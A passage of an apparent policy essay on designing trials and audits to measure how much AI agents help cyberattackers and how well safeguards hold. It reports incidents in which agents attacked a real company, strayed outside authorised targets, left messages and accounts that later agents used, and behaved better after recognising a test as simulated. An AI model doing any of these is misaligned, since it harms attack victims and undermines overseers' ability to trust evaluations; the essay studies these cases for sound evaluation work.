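A sample of 150 per group is also large enough for a finding of no difference to be informative. If both versions succeeded 60% of the time, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points, which would rule out a difference of 15 points.

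The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again, so running 30 tasks five times each gives less information than 150 independent trials. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, it gives only as much information as 50 independent trials. The trials are also not independent if agents communicate. At OpenAI, agents shared what they learned, and at AISI, one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Researchers need to isolate the agents from one another as well as from the internet, and reset the network after every trial.

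Fewer tasks are needed if every version gets the same ones, because no version can then get easier tasks by luck. If two versions get different results on only a quarter of the tasks, about 85 tasks are enough to detect the same 15-point difference.

Even if a safeguarded agent completes no attacks in 300 independent trials, its true success rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of completing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, 10,000 similar attempts would lead to about 100 successful attacks. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

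With 150 tasks, each in an authorised and an unauthorised form, and three versions of the model, the experiment needs 900 trials. AISI estimated that a long run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs $85, so at that price the trials would cost roughly $76,500. Newer models may cost more, but the main expense would probably be building 150 tasks that are different enough to count as independent.

### People with and without agents

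Uplift also depends on the person using the agent. A second trial would randomly assign novices and experts to a safeguarded agent, an unrestricted agent or no AI, making six groups. The groups without AI should still have ordinary security tools and a separate computer for web searches, or the trial would exaggerate what AI adds. Two more groups could use an open-weight model, the main alternative to a closed one.

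Yu and colleagues have already run part of this comparison. They paired 40 people, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly chose one person from each pair to use Claude Code during an eight-hour test. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model, which they chose partly because its safeguards rarely interrupted authorised work, so it was closer to the unrestricted agent than the safeguarded one. People with the agent made more valid findings and reached more machines, although the highest individual score came from someone without it. Those with the agent also strayed outside the authorised targets much more often, which is another reason to isolate the network.

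When Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone, it failed to get into any of the internal machines. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. A person can improve an agent's results or make them worse, depending on the task and the person. A trial needs some agents working alone so that researchers can tell which effect the person is having.

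Including an unrestricted model also has a precedent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The trial had 30 experts in three groups, used both the ordinary and the helpful-only versions of Claude 3, and found no significant uplift. But with ten people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a very large effect, such as an increase from 20% to 80%.

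Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% would take about 150 people in each of the six groups, or 900 people working eight hours each. A trial with 40 per group is more realistic, but it could reliably detect only differences of about 30 points, such as 20% versus 50%. That might be enough for novices, if agents now help them as much as the RAND team's later tests suggest. It probably wouldn't be enough for experts, who may gain more in speed than in success, so the trial should also record how long each step takes.

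### What the trials would leave open

No trial of this kind can show how many real attackers would give up, because participants have agreed to keep working. Yu and colleagues also paid theirs 1,000 yuan for completing the study. A real attacker may stop at the first refusal or download another model.

Agents may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tested two newer models in it, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because the models had correctly identified the simulation, the result is weak evidence of what they would do on a real network, as Anthropic acknowledges.

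Researchers can partly test why an agent goes ahead with an attack by changing one clue at a time. Anthropic reran parts of the session in which Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5 responded less to clues that its target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The same method could show whether an agent uses evidence about permission or relies only on what the user says.

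An isolated network also can't reproduce the variety of real targets. Researchers can add people who try to detect and block the attacker, but a trained team waiting for an attack is a poor substitute for a small company's only administrator, who may be off work when one starts.

### What developers would have to release

The developers' own records are the best source on how many attackers give up. The figures should count accounts as well as sessions, since a few successful attackers can produce most of the sessions. A developer would report how many accounts asked for help with an intrusion, how many were refused by the model, blocked by a classifier or banned, and how many tried again afterwards. It would also have to state how it counts requests passed to a weaker model, as happens under Fable 5's safeguards.

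These counts would include only the misuse that the developer noticed. Outside reviewers could estimate the rest by reading a random sample of security-related sessions that no safeguard had flagged. They would need a separate category for dual-use requests whose purpose is unclear.

Developers should also publish indicators of compromise. Because these can't show the agent's part in an intrusion, an auditor could confirm it by comparing the commands in the developer's session records with the victim's own logs. If the times and actions match, records from both sides support the developer's account of what the agent did.

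Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows why outsiders should check such counts. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found them while gathering material requested by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, before METR had begun its investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

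#### Existing commitments

Several plans for outside audits exist, but they don't yet require this kind of reporting. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported on a voluntary agreement between the White House and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that followed. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and none of the five dated commitments requires a company to publish counts of attempted misuse.

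Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team is getting access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for their work.

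The terms of access matter a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

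Even with this access, Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A binding right of access would reduce this pressure.

Both reviews were about models misbehaving on their own. An audit of misuse would involve customers' conversations, most of them innocent, so auditors would probably have to read them on the developer's premises with names removed.

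### Enough to check, too little to copy

Publishing everything would let anyone check the trial, but it would also give attackers a tested set of methods. Most of what readers need to judge the result is harmless to publish: the number and type of tasks, the effort limits, the scoring rules, and the counts of successes, refusals and blocks for each version. Researchers can withhold the exact requests, the working attack code and the full transcripts.

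Researchers can still prove that they didn't change the test after seeing the results. Before the trial, they would publish a digital fingerprint of the tasks and the analysis plan. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them. An auditor with the originals could later confirm the match, and a second team could rerun a random selection of the trials under the same security rules. Details of any previously unknown flaw should go first to whoever can fix it.

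The 2026 incidents offer some examples of how to handle sensitive material. AISI notified GitHub, the software platform its agents had used, before publishing, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld others to protect the organisations involved.

Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty direct quotations from its models' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Their report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. A misuse audit should include a similar statement and give the reason for each important omission, because a company could otherwise withhold an embarrassing number by calling it a security risk.
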